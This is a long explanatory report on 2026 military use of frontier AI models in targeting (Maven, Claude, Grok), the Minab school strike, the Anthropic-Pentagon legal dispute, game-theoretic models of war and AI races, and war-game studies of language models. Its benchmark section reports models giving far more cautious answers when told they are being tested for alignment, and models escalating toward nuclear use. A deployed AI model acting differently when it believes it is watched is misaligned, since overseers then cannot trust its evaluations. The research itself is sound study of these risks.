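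Bullock was puzzled that the Pentagon accepted the March language so soon after punishing Anthropic for requesting something very similar. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas". Tillipman's better explanation is that the two companies differed over who would interpret the limits. Anthropic wanted prohibitions it could enforce itself, while OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. Altman accepted this arrangement when he told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

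The government has publicly described the deal in simpler terms than OpenAI has. University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon's Deal With OpenAI* (2026) reports that a State Department official wrote that the contract permits "all lawful use". Rozenshtein thought that either OpenAI knew its red lines were weak and wanted good publicity, or it understood the contract differently from the Pentagon. A misunderstanding could cause more trouble later, because the two sides might discover it only when a filter blocked something the Pentagon believed it had bought. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, so other companies could inherit the same ambiguity.

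## 2026: what happened when the models were used in military operations

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The order allowed a six-month phase-out, and according to press reports, the Pentagon kept using Claude in its main targeting software. A Pentagon official later confirmed in a sworn declaration that the military had used Grok in the same software. Most of what the public knows about what the two models did comes from unnamed officials.

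### The Maduro raid and the question to Palantir

Claude had probably been used in an operation before. On January 3, American special forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on February 13 that the forces had used Claude through Palantir, citing people familiar with the matter. Reuters' *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) says the agency could not immediately verify this. In Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*, an Anthropic spokesperson declined to discuss any operation but said every use of Claude had to comply with the company's usage policies. Some accounts say Claude helped plan the raid, which could mean anything from proposing a route to summarizing reports for the people who chose the route.

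After the raid, someone at Anthropic contacted Palantir, and accounts differ on what they said. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture*, citing the *Journal*, says an employee asked a counterpart how the operation had used Claude. Scientific American reports that an executive asked whether the operation had used Claude at all. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026) cites an Axios report that the company raised concerns. The inquiry alarmed the Pentagon, though Anthropic denied meaning to signal disapproval of any operation.

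Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, cited an episode of this kind in his March 2 memorandum on the supply-chain risk designation. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude in "our warfighting systems" during active operations, and that the contract clearly permitted this use. He later attributed the comment to an unnamed executive speaking to a software vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the record did not show whether the executive's concern was Claude's ability to do the task, a moral or legal objection, or something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

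The details in the court's order fit the Maduro raid and Palantir, though the order does not name the operation or the vendor. If the match is right, Michael's memorandum is the closest thing to official confirmation that Claude was used in the raid.

The Pentagon had some reason to be uneasy, because a supplier that disliked an operation might hesitate over the next contract or complain to the press. But Anthropic could not see for itself how the military used its models, so it had few ways to learn whether customers were following its usage policy other than asking the integrator. If the Pentagon treats such a question as hostile, the policy becomes almost impossible to enforce.

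### How a language model fits into Maven Smart System

According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven Smart System gives analysts one shared map of data they once had to collect from separate systems. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, draw yellow boxes around possible targets. An operator can select one, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach, order a strike and watch the result, all in the same program.

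Palantir connects language models through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets analysts ask questions in plain English, upload documents for the model to read, and build assistants for particular jobs. A former Maven technology chief said the models can also search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, and suggest courses of action.

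Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) divides the targeting process into six steps. The table adds descriptions from CSIS and press reports of what the software does at each step.

| Step | What software can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Suggest courses of action | A commander asks for options |
| Target list | Flag objects, summarize intelligence, propose and rank targets | Intelligence staff check the labels, nominate targets and keep a "no strike" list |
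| Choice of weapon | Rank weapons and aircraft by time, distance and fuel | A specialist matches weapons to targets |
| Legal review | No specific use reported | A lawyer advises the commander, usually a three-star officer, who approves targets |
| War plan | Simulate battle scenarios | Planners turn the list into a plan |
| Orders | Pass on the order and assess the damage | Operations staff send orders to units |

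People make decisions at every step, but most of them rely on earlier work. An officer approving a strike sees a location, a label and a priority that other people and software have already produced, and may have no easy way to tell if the label is wrong.

Sources disagree about how much of this Claude did. *Washington Post* reporting, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), says Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, and that pairing it with Claude sped up the campaign. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the *Journal* as listing "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" among Claude's tasks. Defense One argues that Claude did not recommend targets directly, but helped coordinate the other software and made it easier to operate.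 It also says Maven could already combine data and assess damage without a language model.

Some later articles credited Claude with targeting work that the *Post*'s sources had credited to Maven as a whole. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But existing databases or computer vision may have supplied most of those targets.

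### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The scale of the bombing is much better documented. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform enabled American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). According to Breaking Defense, he told a conference that the strikes took 38 days, which works out to about 340 targets a day.

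It's harder to tell how much of that speed came from AI. CSIS calls the first day's total of more than 1,000 a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven Smart System, while Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 offers a cleaner comparison. It found that about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a 2003 targeting team of more than 2,000, though exercises are easier than war.

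Stanley said Maven had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and that the time needed to synchronize targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The first figure probably describes individual tasks, such as searching data, and the second is more informative about a whole campaign. The United States had been preparing target lists for a possible war with Iran for decades, so striking 1,000 targets in a day doesn't mean that people or models found them all that day.

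A court filing in June named a language model, which Stanley's statement to Congress had not done. The Justice Department was seeking to dismiss a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, over gas turbines at an xAI data center. According to Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief said Grok was already in use within Maven. Gizmodo reports that in its memo, the government credited Grok with helping American forces send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets, over a period the filing gave as 96 hours. Ynetnews' *Pentagon used Musk's Grok AI to fire thousands of missiles at Iran* calls this the first explicit acknowledgment by a senior American official that the military had used a chatbot in strikes on Iran.

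The government was arguing that xAI's electricity supply mattered to national defense, so it had an incentive to make Grok's contribution sound large. The timing also raises doubts, because Axios reported xAI's agreement to put Grok on classified systems only five days before the war, in *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). If the 96 hours were the first four days of fighting, the military had barely had time to install Grok. Grok may have played a minor part, or the 96 hours may have come later.

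### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175 people, most of them children. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

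The building had once been part of a neighboring naval base, but walls had separated the two for about a decade. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected a human error common in wartime. The Decoder cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, but others missed it because the military's systems did not share information.

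Bloomberg's later investigation attributed a larger role to AI, reporting that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review also blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

These accounts are compatible. An outdated database entry does no harm if someone checks it before a strike. Software that quickly turns the entry into a ranked target with coordinates can leave less time for that check and make it seem less necessary. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, said such deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI can speed up such errors (O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

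But any link to a frontier model is unproven. Maven contains many kinds of software, and no published evidence shows that Claude or Grok proposed the school as a target. A former senior defense official told the *Post* it would be surprising if the building had not already been on a target list. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with earlier American errors, including a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people.

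Better AI might even have prevented the strike by connecting the analyst's note to the target list. Cukor, Maven's first director, recalled that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Commanders can use the time AI saves to check targets more carefully or to strike more of them. Stanley's statement to Congress gives figures for targets, users and hours saved, but not for mistakes caught. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), there is also no evidence that early Maven strikes reduced civilian harm.

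Maven's computer vision was about 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. The models may have improved since, but the known failures in Minab mainly involved outdated information, which better object recognition alone might not have fixed.

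Central Command received the Pentagon's findings in April, but an official told CNN that the military needed to examine failures going back years (Egypt Independent). The Senate Armed Services Committee has since passed a bill that would limit Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the report, according to Amnesty International USA. He had not released it by late November, O'Connor reports.

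### Why no usage limit came into play

There is no public evidence that Anthropic invoked a usage limit over Iran or that Claude refused a request there. Neither of the two limits Anthropic had insisted on keeping prohibits using Claude to list foreign targets for an officer to approve.

Anthropic's existing terms may have been stricter, since Michael had said they barred him from using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. If that restriction also applied to Palantir's system on February 28, the Pentagon may have breached it, but Anthropic does not appear to have alleged this. Its lawsuit mentioned the attack, apparently to show that the Pentagon still relied on Claude, but it cited press reports as its source, so even Anthropic was learning about its model's use in war from the news.

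A limit on fully autonomous weapons also does little to ensure careful review, because an officer can meet it by studying a target for only ten seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time available for review was "exceedingly small". A contract could require someone to check each proposed target against recent imagery, or require the Pentagon to report how often reviewers reject what the software proposes. The two limits Anthropic defended and the clauses OpenAI has published require neither.

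The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's Claude after calling the company a risk because it had no ready replacement. Michael said that connecting models to classified systems takes so much work that "it wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models". According to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), unnamed sources said the military would keep using Claude until it could phase in an alternative. The Marine Corps moved sooner, and one of its colonels said on March 20 that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

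Removing software during a war is risky, so the gradual withdrawal doesn't prove that the Pentagon's concerns were insincere. But if its leaders had expected Anthropic to sabotage Claude during an operation, they would hardly have relied on it for the opening attack.

Outsiders cannot see the analysts' prompts, the models' outputs, or which program first proposed a given target. The most useful missing figure is the share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected. If they rejected almost none while forces were striking 340 targets a day, either the target lists were excellent or the approvals were mostly a formality. The strike on Minab is evidence that the lists were not excellent.

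## Whether these partnerships make war more or less likely

The operations in Venezuela and Iran show how armed forces use frontier models once leaders have decided to fight. Whether contracts with AI developers make that decision more likely is a separate question, and the contracts are too recent for anyone to answer it from data on how often wars start. Both sides of the argument rely on theories about why wars start. Since 2024, researchers have also run experiments in which language models play national leaders or advise them.

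### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why states fight even though war is costly and both sides would gain by agreeing beforehand to the division that a war would probably produce. Suppose two states dispute a good worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 0.1. War is then worth 0.4 to each state (0.5 minus 0.1), so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 0.4. These divisions make up the bargaining range, in which each state's share of the disputed good falls between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of the range equals the two sides' combined costs of war.

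Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach the deal. They may disagree about who would win, or about how much the other side is willing to suffer, because each has private information and a reason to bluff. Or they may agree on both but not trust each other to keep a bargain, since no world authority enforces it, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. He was less convinced by a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, and Powell (2006) treats those cases as commitment problems too.

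Fearon's theory leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who escape the harm caused by the wars they start, although he thinks both matter. *War Is in the Error Term* adds that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular crisis ends in war partly depends on chance. The theory can therefore suggest whether a contract makes war more or less likely, but it can't predict a war.

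### The case that partnerships lower the risk

AI developers made this case when they opened their models to armed forces. Amodei, OpenAI and Google all wanted democracies to stay ahead, and Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, made a similar point about China. The strongest version of the argument is that military AI will exist whatever American companies decide, since China's army is buying it too. If American companies refused, they would only help less scrupulous governments, whereas a clear lead for democracies would convince those governments that an attack would fail.

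Fearon's theory supports only part of this. If AI raises one side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, the bargaining range moves from between 0.4 and 0.6 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but stays the same width. The stronger state can demand more and the weaker one has to accept less, so a lead doesn't in itself make war less likely. A lead helps if both sides can see it, because they have less to disagree about. But a lead in AI is hard to see. A rival can count tanks in satellite images, but it can't easily judge how much a language model improves an army's planning, and governments keep most of the contracts secret. Fearon points out that a rising state may even seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realize.

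Better information, such as the early warning that Anthropic hoped Claude would provide, is a more convincing reason to expect peace. Fearon suspected that leaders misjudge relative power more often because they reason poorly than because the enemy hides its strength. He knew of no clear case in which leaders took an opponent's firmness as a sign of greater military strength than they had expected. If he is right, a tool that helps analysts question their assumptions could prevent some wars. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists related arguments, including that models can process more information than people and may decide less emotionally. But a government could also use better intelligence to choose targets for a surprise attack.

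Partnerships also give the military access to expertise on how the models fail, through the developers' risk forecasts and the OpenAI engineers who work alongside its staff. An army that built its own models, or bought them from a careless supplier, would have less of this knowledge. But the knowledge helps only if the military acts on it, and the Pentagon did not accept Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability.

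### Speed, cheaper force and trust in the machine

The opposing case predates frontier models. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes two of the writers who made it. Paul Scharre warned about algorithms that act faster than people can deliberate. James Johnson argued that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could disrupt the careful signaling that keeps nuclear rivals from war.

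In Fearon's theory, speed is dangerous when it gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first. If striking first raises the chance of winning to 0.55 for either of the same two evenly matched states, each needs more than 0.45 of the prize to prefer peace to attacking first, so the bargaining range is half as wide. If striking first raises the chance to 0.65, each needs more than 0.55, which they can't both have. No peaceful division is then stable, even though both states would still prefer many divisions to war.

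AI that finds and ranks targets quickly could create a first-strike advantage if it let one side destroy the other's forces before they could respond. Fearon doubted that such advantages often cause war by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept.

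Reducing the losses from fighting has a milder effect in Fearon's theory. If AI cuts the attacker's losses from 0.1 to 0.02 of the prize, the attacker will want at least 0.48 of it instead of 0.4. This narrows the range of deals both sides would prefer to war, but neither side gains from moving first, so a deal can still hold. The bigger danger probably comes from leaders who do not bear the losses themselves, a case Fearon set aside. A campaign that needs fewer soldiers and staff gives their voters less reason to object.

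Over-trust in AI could raise the risk of war even if the technology gives nobody an advantage. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials may come to follow a model's advice with little thought, which would in practice leave the decision to the model. They cite evidence of such reliance in other fields, and a 2021 study by Emery which found that war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Emery suspected that the computers left out harms of war that are hard to count, and that players need to feel how serious a decision is. This evidence is only suggestive for language models. A model that gives reasons in plain English may be more persuasive than older software, but it also gives a skeptical officer something to check.

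Misplaced trust in AI is most dangerous in a nuclear crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that nuclear crises have been rare and that each depended heavily on the history of the states involved. An AI system trained on other kinds of crisis is therefore more likely to miss or misread a signal.

### A state that expects to fall behind

A rival's expected lead in military AI is a particularly worrying cause of war because it can lead to war even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a state expects its rival to have much better military AI soon. If it fights now, while it is still fairly strong, it can expect 0.4 of the prize in every period, after subtracting losses from the war. If it waits, the rival may offer concessions, but it can offer at most the whole prize for one period. After that, the rival is strong enough to leave the declining state only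 0.15 per period, just enough to keep it from fighting a war it would probably lose.

Over three periods, peace yields the declining state 1 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.3 and war yields 1.2, so it prefers peace. Over four periods, peace yields 1.45 and war yields 1.6, so the declining state attacks. The rival would gladly promise more than 0.15 to prevent this, and both states would be better off if it kept that promise, but it would have no reason to do so once it was strong. Fearon writes that the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it expects no attack.

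A contract with an AI developer could change every number in this example:

| Number | How a contract could change it | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 per period from fighting now | The declining state's own contract raises it by speeding up targeting; the rival's lowers it by improving defenses right away | At 0.35, peace is better over four periods (1.45 against 1.4) |
| The whole prize once, from waiting | Secret terms make the rival's offer harder to believe; terms that outsiders can inspect make it more credible | If the offer is worth only 0.8, war is better even over three periods (1.2 against 1.1) |
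| 0.15 in each later period | A rival with exclusive access to the best models can leave less; if both sides can get similar models, it must leave more | Above 0.2, peace is better over four periods |
| Number of periods | Models trained on military data may make a lead last; models that are out of date within months shorten it | With the other numbers unchanged, war is better from the fourth period on |

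Under Fearon's general condition for an indefinite future, the declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². The terms p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's losses from war, and δ is the value it puts on the next period relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, the losses from war equal the value of the whole prize for one period, and the rival's chance of winning is now 0.5, then an expected rise to 0.57 is enough to cause a war.

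Power shifts of that size must be far more common than wars, so the formula leaves out a lot. Real leaders can't be sure that a predicted lead will appear, and a lagging state can try to catch up. Fearon notes that a rising state can limit or give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, but they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that their fear of Russia, combined with other causes, made them more willing to risk war. Fear of a rival's AI would probably work the same way.

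Usage limits like Anthropic's do little to reassure foreign governments, which usually can't see whether the other side is keeping to them. The company and its own government can also change the limits at any time.

### Why a race can reduce caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a different danger, that the winner of a technology race builds an AI that causes a disaster. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

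A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is then more likely to end in disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team ends up choosing a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. With μ at 1.5 and e at 1, two teams each choose 0.75 and five teams each choose 0.3. A team benefits from its precautions only if it wins. With five teams, each has a one-in-five chance of winning and so has less reason to take precautions, while cutting them improves its chances as much as it would with two teams.

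Knowledge also reduces caution. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for the same values of μ and e:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% |

A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have a chance of winning. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead, although one with a big lead can be careful. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. With the importance of capability (μ) at 4 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance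 of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

Hegseth's January memorandum, which put speed ahead of perfect alignment, reflects the reasoning of the teams in the model. Google must give the Pentagon reports on adversaries' AI, and these reports could provide the kind of knowledge that makes close rivals less careful. Sharing safety research could have the opposite effect by making precautions easier to take, though the model doesn't include that.

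But military AI has no single finish line. An army that fields a faulty system may also suffer much of the damage itself, and the model leaves out this reason to be careful. Nobody has measured μ or e for the United States and China. The model shows how a race could become reckless even if every team understood the danger, but it isn't evidence that any race has.

### Language models as national leaders

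Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first large experiments on how language models behave in a conflict. In each run, eight fictional nations, all played by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Runs began in peacetime, after an invasion, or after a cyberattack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their arms and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

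*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added human players. National security experts and language models played the same game about a crisis between the United States and China, and they agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or asked only for the team's decision. The models also couldn't reproduce the effect of a player's background. All the models in these two experiments are now long out of date, but later researchers have built on the methods.

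Payne had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Over 21 games and 329 turns:

- tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games, and 76 percent reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike;
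- no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession;
- opponents backed down after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions;
- GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one.

The 95 percent figure sounds more alarming than it is. The LessWrong forum post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or worse in at most 11 percent of its actions. An average game had about 31 actions. If each carried an independent 10 percent chance of nuclear use, about 96 percent of games would include it. Real choices in a crisis aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a modest chance of nuclear use per decision can make it nearly certain over a long crisis.

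The post's main objection is about accidents in Payne's game, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps more severe, and never with a milder one. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which an accident then escalated. Payne reports this clearly, but he also says GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to go that far.

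The scoring is a more serious problem. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, so escalation was a good way to win. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and the main drawback of fighting was the damage to both sides' forces. The players therefore had little to gain from a compromise, which removes much of Fearon's puzzle. Their refusal to concede anything may only have been a sensible response to the scoring.

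GPT-5.2's change under a deadline is harder to dismiss, because games with and without deadlines were scored the same way. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Even so, a buyer should not assume that a model restrained in one test will be restrained in another.

### What the newer tests add

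Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, avoided the scoring problem by asking models for a single recommendation in each of 151 expert-written scenarios. The researchers, from CSIS and the defense contractor Scale AI, varied the country the model was advising and the wording of the question. They asked eight models each version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In crises that could escalate, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

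The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once might therefore act on advice that the model would not repeat. Models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

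The language a model works in can affect its decision to launch as much as the facts of the scenario. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether a nuclear power should strike an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When the nuclear power was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the 30 Japanese ones. In a separate test with English prompts, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut its launch rate from 93 to 37 percent. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

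Those launch rates are weak evidence of what a model would advise in a real conflict, because Touchent presented the decision as a board game, told the model that its leaders expected to win, and left out civilians. A nuclear strike carried no penalty and guaranteed victory. The comparison between languages is more informative because only the language changed, and it suggests that military users could alter a model's restraint unintentionally by switching languages.

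*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports the most relevant result for procurement. Chupilkin asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in scenarios that varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added one sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. The added sentence lowered average willingness from about 21 to 7, with a decrease in every model.

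The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, but when it was included, civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the relative weight they gave to civilian deaths. A Pentagon acceptance test that looks like a test could therefore make a model seem more cautious than it will be in use. A contract could require tests that look like ordinary work.

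All these researchers used models that any customer could buy or download or, in a few cases, older research versions. The Pentagon's special versions, such as Claude Gov, might be more aggressive, or they might just answer more questions.

### What games between models cannot show about commanders

Panda and Reddie argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games between language models provide data about the models but very little about people. Armed forces run war games to learn how people decide under pressure, and afterward ask the players why they acted as they did. Those players bring careers, professional habits and loyalties that a model doesn't have. Payne suggests that models may also lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

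Panda and Reddie have a plausible explanation for why models escalate. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer texts are about how to accept defeat or end a war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts seldom appear in the texts that developers train on. If this is right, models have learned more about how states talk about nuclear war than about how leaders make decisions. A commander who knew this could discount a model's advice, but an inexperienced one might not.

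A few studies include people, but they don't test how people respond to a model's advice. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), fifteen NATO defense attachés and senior military representatives played against a Russian team run by ChatGPT, in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. Because the model was their opponent, the game can't show whether they would have followed its recommendations. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gives models the same briefings and options as human participants in crisis exercises, which allows a direct comparison, but the people and models respond separately. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and they list the effect of models on human decisions as future work.

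### What a test of the contracts would need

Experiments have tested how AI models answer questions about war, and the results are good reason not to rely on a single answer. The claims that link partnerships to war remain arguments. Those about deterrence through a lead in AI, first-strike advantage and preventive war are based on theory and a few historical cases, and the race model's conclusions depend on its assumptions. Some evidence from other fields and older computers supports the concern about over-trust.

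None of the experiments varies the contract. Researchers could do this by giving officers the same simulated crisis and randomly assigning them different contract terms. One group would have a model under an "any lawful use" clause. A second would have the same model with a usage limit, and a third would have to check each recommendation against a separate source before acting on it. The researchers could compare how often each group followed bad advice and how quickly each group escalated.

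Researchers running a wargame could tell some of the opposing teams the terms of a government's contract with an AI developer and keep them from others. If the informed teams made fewer preemptive attacks, governments would have a reason to publish at least some of the terms. The game could be ready within months, but it couldn't show whether a lead in AI deters a rival for years, or whether fear of that lead eventually provokes an attack.

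## March to November 2026: two courts judge the exclusion of Anthropic

Defense Secretary Hegseth used two statutes to exclude Anthropic on March 3, and the challenge to each went to a different court. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the exclusion under the older statute, along with the broader orders of February 27. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the newer statute by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic won most of its arguments in California, but it remains shut out of Pentagon work because of the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

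### One decision, two statutes

Both statutes let officials keep a risky supplier out of government computer systems. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2011. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

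| | 2011 law (§ 3252) | 2018 law (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or degrade its use | To surveil, deny, disrupt or manipulate its use |
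| Notice to the supplier | Not required beforehand | Required beforehand, with a chance to respond, unless national security is urgent |
| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems, including work by subcontractors | An agency's contracts for the technology, including work by subcontractors |
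| Court | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

The 2011 law also requires the Pentagon to explain to congressional committees which less intrusive measures it considered. According to another Lawfare analysis, the law restricts court review when the Pentagon limits disclosure of its decision. Lin reviewed the decision anyway, and the government filed its whole record on her public docket.

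Hegseth's order of February 27 barred Pentagon contractors from doing even unrelated business with Anthropic, but neither law authorizes such a ban. The government conceded in Lin's court that he had no statutory authority for that part of the order, though he had not withdrawn it by August.

Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the February orders and the exclusion under the 2011 law. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency suspension of her ruling. In its *Order* (2026) of April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law but sped up the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against their reluctance to manage how the Pentagon obtains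 AI during a war.

### Lin's ruling on speech and a fair hearing

A company that accuses the government of retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win if it proves it would have acted the same way without the speech.

Lin found strong evidence of motive in the Pentagon's documents. In a March 2 memorandum, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had also announced the designation the day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms.

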